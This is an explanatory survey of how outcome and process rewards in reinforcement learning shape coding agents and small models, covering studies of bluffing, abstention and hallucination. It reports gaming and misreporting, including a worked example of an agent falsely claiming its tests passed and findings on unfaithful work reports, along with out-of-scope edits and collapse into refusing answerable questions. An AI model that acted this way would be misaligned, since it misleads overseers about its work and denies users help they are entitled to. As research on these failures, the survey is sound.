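# Training reward signals for agent behaviour beyond task completion: assumptions, scope and verification

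## What an outcome reward scores and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Coding agents write and repair software. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding, the score usually depends only on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. A score that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward. Training on scores that a program can compute is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, gives low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards, since only the final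 answer needs checking.

People who give an agent a task usually want more than a result that passes. They also want the agent to tell them about any guesses it made on their behalf, leave the rest of the project alone, and give them some reason to believe the work is correct.

### Three behaviours in one request

Suppose the owner of a small customer database asks for a button that exports the customer list as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the values. The database also holds archived customers, but the on-screen list hides them and the owner doesn't mention them.

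Raising assumptions means telling the user about a choice that the request leaves open. The agent can ask a clarifying question before it starts, or it can take the likelier reading and say so in its completion report, the closing statement of what it did. For example, it might note that a customer export leaves out archived customers. An agent that picks a reading without telling the user has made a silent assumption.

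An agent stays within scope when it takes only the actions the request authorises, including any side changes the request makes necessary. Adding a new page address inside the program is in scope because the button needs one. Reformatting other files or upgrading a library is out of scope, even if it makes the project tidier. Extra actions like these, taken in pursuit of the user's goal, are called overeager actions.

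Gathering evidence of correctness means running checks that would reveal a mistake. Here the agent might run the export on sample data, confirm that a company name containing a comma stays in one column, and run the project's existing tests. The completion report then has to match what happened, because the user will often read nothing else.

### From task to update

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a full training loop for a coding agent. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) from the code-hosting site GitHub and a copy of the project from before the fix. The agent sends one command at a time, such as a shell command, a search or an edit to a range of lines. It sees the output of each command and chooses the next based on everything so far. A submit command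 ends the attempt. The full record, including messages, tool calls, tool results and final state, is called the trajectory. A test suite then runs on the finished code, and the trajectory gets a reward of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, with no separate reward for earlier steps.

The tests, which are normally hidden from the agent, tend to come from the project's own history. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds them for the team's own models. It takes an accepted pull request (a proposed change) and splits it into a fix patch, which repairs the program, and a test patch, which changes the tests. It then restores the project to its earlier state. A task is usable only if the new tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is applied. The reward therefore measures whether the agent's code passes whatever checks a developer wrote for one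 fix. The Qwen Team says that unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but "cover only a thin layer of intent".

The model under training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Golubev and colleagues have the policy attempt each task ten times and then compare the attempts with one another. The comparison comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts is its reward minus the group's average:

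A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

Every token (word or word fragment) the agent produces in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a task is proportional to this standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k)) / G when k of the G attempts pass. The update is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when they all pass or all fail, so the model learns nothing from a unanimous group. With eight attempts per problem, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44 per cent on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with recorded solve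 rates. The example below can use Dr. GRPO, the version without the division, because dividing rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor without changing their signs or ratios.

Training with an outcome reward improves performance on what the reward scores. Golubev and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, from about 20 to 39 per cent.

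### Four attempts at the export button

This invented example uses a group of four attempts at the CSV request. The hidden tests check that the button produces a file with a header and one row for each active customer.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sees that the list on the screen omits archived customers, does the same and says so; edits only the files it needs; runs the tests | 1 | +0.25 |
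| B | Omits archived customers without mentioning it; also reformats two unrelated files | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | Writes a correct export, runs no tests, and reports that all tests pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | Asks whether archived customers belong in the file; the training environment contains no user to answer, and the attempt ends without a patch | 0 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 0.75. A, B and C get the same upward push, so the update doesn't favour A's care over B's extra edits or C's false report. D gets a downward push three times as large. (With the original division, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73.) If D had also passed, all four advantages would be zero and A's care would have no effect on the model.

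If the tests had instead required archived customers in the file, A and B would both have failed and received the same reward, even though A openly stated its choice and B did not. The reward depends on whether the guess matched the tests, not on whether the user was told about it.

Within a group, the average advantage of the attempts that show a behaviour, minus the average advantage of those that do not, equals the difference between their pass rates, because the group mean cancels. For asking a question, that difference is 0 − 1 = −1. For the false test claim it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which slightly favours the claim, but only because the attempts without it include D, which failed. Compared with A and B alone, the claim makes no difference. Some of this is noise that averages out over many tasks, but training will reinforce a behaviour that regularly accompanies passing, whether or not it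 caused the pass.

The uniform advantage also fails to separate good steps from bad ones within a single attempt. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to an agent's individual actions, points out that outcome-only training makes redundant or harmful actions more likely when the attempt succeeds anyway, and useful exploration less likely when the attempt fails. B's reformatting is an example of the first problem. In D, training lowers the probability of the question and of any sensible reading of the code that led up to it.

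D's score depends partly on how developers build training sets. Golubev and colleagues list shell commands, an editor, search utilities and the submit command as their agent's tools, and none of these lets it contact a user. They also removed tasks with unclear issue descriptions, one of several filters that cut 21,336 tasks to 7,249. The Qwen Team also filter for clear instructions. This is reasonable, since a correct solution to an unclear task can fail tests for something nobody asked for, which makes the reward misleading. But it also means that the agent rarely meets a task on which it should have asked a question. That is an inference from the set-up, and neither group trained with and without the unclear tasks to measure the effect on how often the agent asks.

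### How far a final check can reach

An outcome reward can cover more than the one in the example does. *CUA-SWE* (2026) concerns agents that both write code and operate the resulting application. Its verifier checks the requested behaviour, designated existing functions and restrictions on permitted changes, and gives zero reward if any requirement fails. Under such a verifier, B would lose its reward if its edits broke a protected function or changed a forbidden file. Harmless reformatting of ordinary files might still go unpenalised, because the verifier can enforce only limits that someone specified beforehand, and only when a breach is detectable in the final state.

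The tests miss C's false report for a different reason. They run on the code, not on the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that an agent can report accurately on an unfinished task or inaccurately on a successful one. They annotated 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24 per cent). The figure shows that the problem is common in finished models in everyday use, but it cannot show that outcome rewards caused it.

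### Ignored, discouraged, or encouraged while it pays

An outcome reward can act on a behaviour in three ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

An outcome reward gives no training signal about behaviour that doesn't change the reward. In the plain pass-or-fail setting, this includes telling the user about an assumption after the work is done, leaving unrelated files alone and reporting truthfully. The model keeps roughly the habits it had before, subject to drift and the accidental correlations described above, and nothing corrects the bad ones.

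An outcome reward discourages behaviour that ends the attempt, as D's question did, or that uses up penalised steps. Golubev and colleagues say that their pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely, and that agents in real use must recognise when to abstain. A wrong patch and no patch both earn 0, so the agent loses nothing by submitting one. Their interpretation follows directly from these payoffs, but they offer it in a closing discussion and did not measure overconfidence to support it.

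The same training loop also applies a length penalty to attempts that reach a threshold of L steps. It adds (L − n) / (T − L) to the reward for an attempt of n steps, where T is the maximum number of steps, so the added term falls linearly from 0 to −1. With an illustrative threshold of 40 and a maximum of 80, an attempt of 50 steps loses 0.25. If A's checking took it to 50 steps while B and C finished in under 40, the rewards become 0.75, 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.6875. A's advantage shrinks to about +0.06, while B's and C's rise to about +0.31. The outcome reward alone gave no credit for A's checking, and the penalty now favours the less careful attempts. The penalty has a sound purpose, since agents do get stuck in repetitive loops, but it depends on the number of steps and not on what they were for.

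An outcome reward encourages a behaviour only where that behaviour raises the pass rate. Running tests is the clearest case, because an agent that finds a mistake before submitting can still fix it, so attempts that include testing often pass more. The agent trained by Golubev and colleagues took markedly more steps per attempt in the second stage of training despite a length penalty, but the researchers had also doubled the maximum number of turns, so the reward may not explain the whole increase. On tasks that the agent would pass anyway, checking makes no difference to the reward until the attempt exceeds the length penalty's step threshold, after which further checking lowers it.

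An agent can also run tests without gathering good evidence. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a separate policy to write tests and rewards it for how well those tests separate faulty code from correct code, rather than for execution alone. A penalty on turns still discourages successful attempts that run longer than necessary.

### Process rewards

A process reward is a score for how the agent did the work. It can apply to a single step, a turn or a whole trajectory. A turn is everything the agent produces between two replies from its environment, which in many set-ups is the same as a step.

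*TRIAGE* attaches a process reward to individual steps. A judge model sorts each action into one of four roles, each with a fixed value: 1 for decisive progress, 0.5 for useful exploration, −0.1 for harmless steps that achieve nothing, and −0.5 for steps that do damage or repeat known work. The method multiplies this value by a small weight, 0.2 in two of its three test environments, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. With that weight, if the judge marked B's reformatting as damage, those tokens would lose 0.1 from an advantage of about 0.58. They would still have an advantage of about 0.48 before the final rescaling across the training batch, so a small process reward can reduce the credit from a pass without reversing it.

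The quality of the judge strongly affects the results. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one model trained with plain GRPO had a success rate of 79.6 per cent. With *TRIAGE*, the rate rose to 87.5 per cent when the judge reasoned before labelling, but fell to 76.8 per cent when the same judge model labelled without reasoning.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, scores each turn. A reward model rates each action using the history before it and the tool feedback after it, and the training algorithm compares that rating with the ratings of other attempts at the same turn.

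In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the policy itself compare pairs of whole trajectories that share an outcome. It compares passing attempts on whether they worked efficiently, made a targeted fix, avoided unnecessary changes and verified the result. A good judge using these criteria would rank A above B and C. D would still score below all three, because the extra reward is bounded so that every passing attempt stays ahead of every failing one.

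Scoring process and outcome separately avoids that limit. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate websites and other software, gives full process credit to an agent that finds the right product but then cannot get past a login wall. It still labels the outcome of that attempt a failure.

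## When an unchecked claim pays better than a proof

In the export example, attempt C got no extra reward for reporting that all tests had passed, because the verifier checked only the code. Some training tasks do reward a claim, because the claim is the answer. A model that reviews code, for example, has to say whether the code is right, and the reward has to favour one verdict. A failing test proves the code wrong, but code that passes every test may still be wrong.

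In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what reinforcement learning does when only one of two verdicts can be checked. In their code task, the model sees a specification and a short Python function. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. Evidence that a program can check is called a certificate. The model can also answer CORRECT without giving any evidence.

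One function in the task should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term is 9 but the function returns 7, so a single call exposes the fault. Before reinforcement learning, one of the models called this function correct in its single most likely answer, though three of its eight sampled answers contained a valid counterexample.

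A verdict of CORRECT earns a reward of b on any program. A verdict of BUGGY earns r if its counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. CORRECT on a faulty program is therefore a bluff, a wrong verdict that earns b because the verifier cannot check it. BUGGY with a counterexample is an attempt, and p is the share of attempts that the checker accepts.

Bottman and Oblomkov planted the bugs themselves, so they could have caught every bluff by running hidden tests. They deliberately left those tests out of the reward so that each faulty program would stand in for one whose fault the tests miss. Their experiments therefore measure what training does when tests miss a fault, not how often real test suites miss one.

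### When the bluff pays better

Suppose the policy answers one faulty program n times, with k bluffs and n − k attempts. The expected average reward in the group is

(k·b + (n − k)·p·r) / n

Subtracting this average from the expected reward of each kind of answer, as the simplest form of GRPO does, gives the expected advantages:

A_bluff = ((n − k) / n) · (b − pr)

A_attempt = (k / n) · (pr − b)

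The mix of bluffs and attempts in a group changes the size of these advantages but never their sign. In every group that contains both, the update on average favours the bluff if b exceeds pr and the attempt if pr exceeds b, so honesty should survive training when pr/b is greater than 1.

One of the models started with p = 0.77. If b and r both equal 1, either verdict can earn one point, but an attempt earns only 0.77 on average. In a group of eight answers, four of them bluffs, the expected average reward is 0.885, so a bluff has an expected advantage of +0.115 and an attempt has one of −0.115. Training therefore pushes the model towards the wrong verdict, even though its counterexamples work more than three times out of four. Training favours attempts only if r exceeds b/0.77, or about 1.30 times b. At r = 1.5, for example, the bluff's expected advantage is about −0.08 and the attempt's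 is about +0.08.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments use logic puzzles instead of code, because Bottman and Oblomkov could generate puzzles at will and check either verdict exactly. Each puzzle, written in the logic language Datalog, consists of some facts, some rules and a goal, and the task is to decide whether the goal follows. For example, if the facts are A and B, one rule derives C from A and B, and another derives D from C, then the goal D follows. If the second rule derives D from F instead, D doesn't follow. A complete list of everything that follows, with a reason for each entry, certifies the answer UNDERIVABLE. An answer of DERIVABLE without a valid proof receives a reward of b, so it corresponds to CORRECT in code.

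Honesty means the share of underivable puzzles, or of faulty programs, on which the model gives the honest verdict. A run survives if honesty ends at 60 per cent or more and collapses if it ends at 20 per cent or less. Four of the seven conditions are puzzles at two depths (proofs two or three levels deep), each with and without sharpening, an earlier training phase that rewards only valid certificates and raises p. The other three are two code models and an abstention task. The table includes only ratios at which all the runs had the same outcome, and gives the nearest one on each side of the threshold.

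| Task | Starting model | p | All runs collapse at pr/b | All runs survive at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two levels | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, two levels | the same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three levels | Qwen2.5, 3 billion, fine-tuned longer | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Puzzles, three levels | the same, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
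| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, abstention | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, in any condition. This is a good result for a prediction that has no fitted constants and uses a success rate measured before training. Below the threshold, collapse can be fast and nearly total. At a ratio of 0.80, a two-level model that began about 99 per cent honest fell to 85 per cent after 20 training steps and 1 per cent after 40.

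The brackets are loose, though. Most of their endpoints come from a single run each, and for code the threshold could be anywhere from 0.95 to 2. Two brackets lie entirely below 1, so some runs did not collapse even though the simple comparison predicts that they would.

The threshold also depends on whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which these runs do not do. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with the division, the two-level model's threshold would fall from r = 1.30b to about r = b. Just above r = b, a group whose attempts all succeed has rewards that differ very little, so dividing by their small spread magnifies the push towards the attempt. They did not train a model with the division, but many implementations divide by default, so the calculation matters for anyone who wants to use the 1.30 figure.

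### The pull of correct programs

The comparison of pr with b considers only faulty programs. The training set also contains correct programs, for which CORRECT is the right verdict. Each update on a correct program makes that verdict more likely, and because the model uses the same weights for every program, some of the change carries over to faulty ones.

The fuller condition for a training step to raise honesty is

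p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c) / (W_t · b)

The weighted success rate p̃ gives most weight to faulty programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, because a group with only one verdict cannot shift the balance between them. W_t measures how much the model's verdicts still vary on faulty programs, and W_o measures the same for correct ones. A program adds 1/4 to the total if the model is equally likely to give either verdict, and nothing if it always gives the same one. On a correct program, c is the difference in reward between the right verdict and the wrong one. The ratio s measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on faulty ones, relative to an update on faulty programs. It would be 0 if the model handled faulty and correct programs independently, and 1 if every update moved all verdicts alike.

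The expected reward for an attempt must exceed the reward for a bluff by enough to offset the pull of the correct programs too. For the Qwen coder before training, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c equalled b, so κ was about 0.9. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only when pr/b is above about 2.1, where p is the plain success rate.

The formula is an approximation that assumes each step is small and replaces the effect of each program on every other with an average for each kind of pair. It predicts only the direction of the next step. Where a run ends depends on how p̃ and κ change along the way.

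### Attempts can improve before they disappear

A checker rewards only certificates that work, so training under it makes the model better at producing them. Below the threshold, bluffs replace attempts while the remaining attempts succeed more often, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race. Honesty can recover if the current success rate rises above b/r while the model still makes attempts. If the attempts stop first, the checker has no working certificates to reward.

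The checker was compared with a lottery to isolate the effect of checking. The lottery gives an honest verdict a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the certificate is valid. Both give the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's expected reward rises as the model improves.

At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, all four runs under the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Under the checker, the success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. The model could have produced this rise by attempting only easy puzzles, so the researchers compared its success with the starting model's success on the same puzzles. The success rate on attempts made during training rose by 12 points,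 of which about 11 came from improvement and 1 from choosing easier puzzles.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, two ended between the cut-offs and two collapsed, while every lottery run collapsed. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study because both runs in each pair began with the same model and average reward.

The checker helps only within narrow limits. On the two-level puzzles, no run recovered at 0.80, and one of two did at 0.93. The two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, so chance seems to decide the outcome near the limit. On the three-level puzzles at 0.92, none of three checked runs reached 60 per cent within 160 steps. They ended at 20 to 47 per cent, against 0 to 0.2 per cent under the lottery. Before those runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov had used a simulation of the race to record a forecast that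 each checked run had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse.

### An early fall that can reverse

Correct programs influence the model most at the start of training, and less as it settles on the right verdict for them. A run with pr/b slightly above 1 can therefore become less honest at first and recover later. On the two-level puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94 per cent, then rose to between 94 and 98 per cent.

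The fall is much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder went from catching 66 per cent of faulty programs to catching none by step 30. It caught 1 per cent at step 60, 32 per cent at step 80 and 39 per cent at step 100. If the run had stopped at step 60, the collapse would have looked permanent.

In a further run at the same ratio, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero. The early fall disappeared, and the coder caught 92 per cent of faulty programs at step 10, compared with 26 per cent when correct programs were included. But by step 30 it also called every correct program faulty. This is one run, but both changes were in the direction the formula predicts.

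### Paying too much for bugs

The carry-over between programs also works in the other direction. If BUGGY earns a very high reward on faulty programs, updates on those programs push the model to answer BUGGY on correct ones too. Above some value of pr/b, this push outweighs the effect of updates on the correct programs. From measurements on the starting models, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated this limit at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3.

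| Model | pr/b | Faulty programs called faulty | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen coder | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen coder | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen coder | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models caught most bugs but also reported bugs in about half the correct programs. This reward would look like the best of the set if it were tested only on faulty programs.

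The held-out set contains equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, so averaging the two columns gives overall accuracy. The Qwen coder scored 73 per cent before training, 76.5 at a ratio of 2, and 69 at a ratio of 3. Phi scored 69.5, 72 and 69.5. With one run per ratio and a standard error of up to 2.7 points on each entry, the gains at a ratio of 2 are too small to rely on. The payoff ratio mostly changed which verdict the models leaned towards, and did much less to improve their ability to tell faulty programs from correct ones.

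The usable range of ratios on code is also narrow. Honesty should rise from the first step when the ratio is above about 2.1, but false alarms should spread when it is above about 2.2.

### Starting generous and cutting later

A designer could avoid bluffing on the puzzles by giving no reward for unproved verdicts. The sharpening runs used such a reward, and honesty stayed between 90 and 99.5 per cent. This doesn't work for code, because the task has no certificate for CORRECT. If CORRECT earned no reward, the model could not earn any reward on a correct program.

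Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The trainer first sets the reward for certificates high enough that pr/b is above 1, and keeps the checker on so that the success rate rises. Once the success rate is high enough that its product with the target r/b also exceeds 1, the trainer lowers the reward to bring r/b to that target. By then the model has also settled its verdicts on the other items, so the early fall should not occur.

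The test used the three-level puzzles with r/b = 1.39. The starting model's success rate, p, was 0.66, so pr/b was 0.92. Sharpening, which served as the generous phase, raised p to 0.77 and pr/b to 1.07. In three runs, the sharpened model stayed at least 67 per cent honest for 160 steps and ended at 78 to 82 per cent. With the same payoffs but no generous phase, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 per cent by the end.

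A single run on the two-level puzzles shows why the checker matters during the generous phase. The model stayed between 89 and 99 per cent honest after the ratio, held at 3 for 100 steps, was cut to 0.95. Bluffs returned after the cut, reached about 8 per cent of answers on underivable puzzles, and then declined. When the lottery replaced the checker in the generous phase, the success rate stayed at 0.76, but after the cut the model fell to 29 per cent honest before recovering to 83 per cent.

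At each depth, all the runs after the cut started from the same model, trained in the generous first phase, so the three-level result replicates only the second phase of the schedule. Nobody has yet tried the schedule on code, where the ceiling limits how generous the first phase can be.

### Chow's rule and the price of a wrong answer

The same arithmetic applies when a model may abstain by saying "I don't know". Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)λ on average by answering. That exceeds zero when

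p > λ / (1 + λ), or equally when λ < λ* = p / (1 − p)

This is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper on recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the classical form, in which a classifier should reject an input when the probability of its best guess is at most 1 minus the penalty for rejecting, with the penalty for an error set to 1. The two forms are equivalent when the penalty for rejecting is 1/(1 + λ). *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents that write queries for clinical databases. It cautions that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated; an overconfident model would answer too often.

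Adding λ to all three rewards connects the rule with the bluff. Training is unchanged, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the group average is subtracted. Abstaining now gives a certain reward of b = λ, and a correct answer gives r = 1 + λ, so the condition pr/b = 1 gives λ* again. Here the certain reward is for saying "I don't know", so collapse means that the model says this even for questions it could have answered.

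Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model that got 70.1 per cent of its answers right. Its threshold penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, two trained models abstained on 1 and 3 per cent of held-out problems, compared with 2 per cent before training. At four times the threshold penalty, both abstained on at least 99 per cent, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight tries.

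Between these extremes, one run at 1.25 times the threshold still answered 94 per cent of problems. Its penalty required an accuracy of 0.75, and training raised the model's accuracy above that within 40 steps. This resembles the recoveries on the puzzles, though the researchers did not run a lottery to confirm the cause. At four times the threshold, the required accuracy was 0.90, and the models reached only 0.80 and 0.77 before they stopped answering.

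Chow's rule, applied problem by problem, would have kept the answers to problems that the model always solved. The model didn't learn the rule in that form. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. They prove that a model can drift towards refusing everything if answering every question loses on average and the decisions to answer different questions share parameters. A loss on hard questions then also lowers the tendency to answer easy ones. This collapse would not happen if the model's decision for each question were independent. In their live tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

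Such a collapse is easy to miss because the reward curve rises towards zero as the model answers fewer questions. Each refusal earns 0, while answering loses reward on average. Che and colleagues also find that when few sampled attempts contain an answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces the designed penalty with an effective penalty of 1. This moves the confidence threshold for answering to 1/2, whatever λ the designer chose. Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply a cut-off for abstaining only when the model is in use.

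A maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separately supports the comparison between certain and uncertain rewards. A small neural network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for walking to a safe square nearby. Under GRPO and a similar algorithm, the network soon went to the safe square every time. With the similar algorithm, it could learn a useful policy when the reward for the safe square was lower than the network's current success rate at reaching the goal. This is the same comparison with r = 1, except that the researchers wanted the network to learn the certain option for cases where it would otherwise fail.

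### What collapsed models still represent

A model that calls every underivable puzzle derivable might no longer be able to tell the two kinds apart. To check, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate derivable from underivable puzzles. They fitted it on the two-level model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

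Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle at random, the probe still scored them in the right order 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But with its original cut-off, it labelled 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable puzzles as derivable, which matches the models' own answers. Training had shifted the activations for underivable puzzles towards the derivable side without merging the two groups.

The collapse is therefore mostly a change in what the model reports, so there is some reason to hope that a better reward could undo it. But the probe covers only one position, just before the answer begins, and detects only linear patterns. Even if a classifier can read a distinction from the activations, the model may not be able to use it to write a valid certificate.

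### From short verdicts to working agents

None of these models was an agent. They had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for 30 to 200 steps. In the puzzle and code tasks, they wrote a verdict followed by a short certificate, without tools. Every code result comes from a single run.

The nearest evidence on agents comes from Deng, Li and colleagues' *Beyond the Verdict* (2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming-contest problems and gave it a sandbox to write and run its own tests. In a trial run, they rewarded only the verdict. Since 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by guessing "faulty" without checking. Its average tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56 and 58 per cent.

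The bluff in this trial was a verdict of "faulty", the opposite of the one in the code experiments above. In both cases, the model could earn the reward without producing evidence. The trial also directly showed an outcome reward reducing how much an agent checks, though this observation comes from one run with a heavily unbalanced training set.

For the final training, Deng and colleagues moved most of the reward to the counterexample. A correct "faulty" verdict receives only 0.05. The model receives another 0.05 if its test-input generator runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input breaks the solution, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. An "accepted" verdict receives the full 1.00, but only when the contest's official tests agree, so a false "accepted" normally receives nothing. After training, the share of faulty programs for which the model found a working counterexample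 rose from 40.61 to 62.67 per cent. Verdict accuracy on a new benchmark of contest programs rose from 71.41 to 87.41 per cent. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't separate the effect of the reward scheme from that of the rest of the training recipe.

The official tests also have gaps. The trained judge found an input that broke a solution with full marks. The input put 200,000 identical entries into one group, which made a loop run 40 billion times. The reward adds 0.10 for valid counterexamples that overturn an official "accepted" verdict.

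Applying the bluffing threshold to an ordinary coding agent requires several further inferences. Hidden tests give no reward for a claim in the completion report, as with attempt C, so the threshold matters only if another part of the reward credits the claim, such as a judge model that reads the report. Neither study measured the size of that credit in the training of real agents, or gave a value of p for evidence gathered over a long task, where the success rate would vary widely between tasks.

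The models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained state a verdict before trying to support it, so they commit before they know whether the certificate will work. An agent with tools can search for a failing input before it gives a verdict. If it finds and confirms one, the certificate is almost certain to earn its reward, and reporting the bug is the better choice whenever r exceeds b. Training then shapes the decision whether to search at all, and a penalty on long attempts discourages searching. This follows from the reward structure, but neither study tests it experimentally.

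## How training on correct answers affects admitting that information is missing

Every mathematics problem in the abstention experiments above had an answer, and the model only had to judge whether it could find it. Some requests, however, leave out a fact needed to answer them correctly. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on correct answers makes models less likely to admit that information is missing. After training, their models nearly always invented the missing information and gave an answer, a side effect the researchers called the hallucination tax.

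### Problems with a fact removed

Shi and colleagues started with 40,307 competition problems that had known answers. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite some of them so that they could no longer be solved. The model could delete a key condition, make a condition vague, add one that conflicts with reality, refer to something the problem never introduces, or remove the question.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The rewritten problem omits the starting number, so other answers are possible. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 gives the same average, as does erasing 21 from 18 to 52. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

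Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 rewrites and judged 86.93 per cent of o3-mini's to be properly unanswerable. So roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was probably faulty, which adds some noise to the reward. The test set was cleaner because people had verified all 246 of its rewritten problems.

The study covered four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. In the baseline runs, the training set held only answerable problems, so "I don't know" always received a reward of 0.

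One of the models declined to answer 30 per cent of a separate, human-labelled set of unanswerable word problems before training, and 8 per cent after the baseline training. On the rewritten test problems, all four models declined 2 per cent or less after this training. Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates fell by more than 80 per cent in some cases. That is a relative fall, and the rates were already low, since the models declined on average no more than about 20 per cent of unanswerable questions before training.

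The researchers then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. The table shows the share of rewritten test problems that each model declined, and its accuracy on two sets of answerable problems, without and with the unanswerable training problems.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
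| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

On three other sets of mathematics problems, accuracy changed by between −4 and +2 points. The competition set, which shows the largest losses, has only 40 problems, although the researchers averaged eight runs on it. The smallest model hardly recovered when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. It needed 30 per cent, and then declined about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions. Larger shares caused greater losses of accuracy on answerable problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

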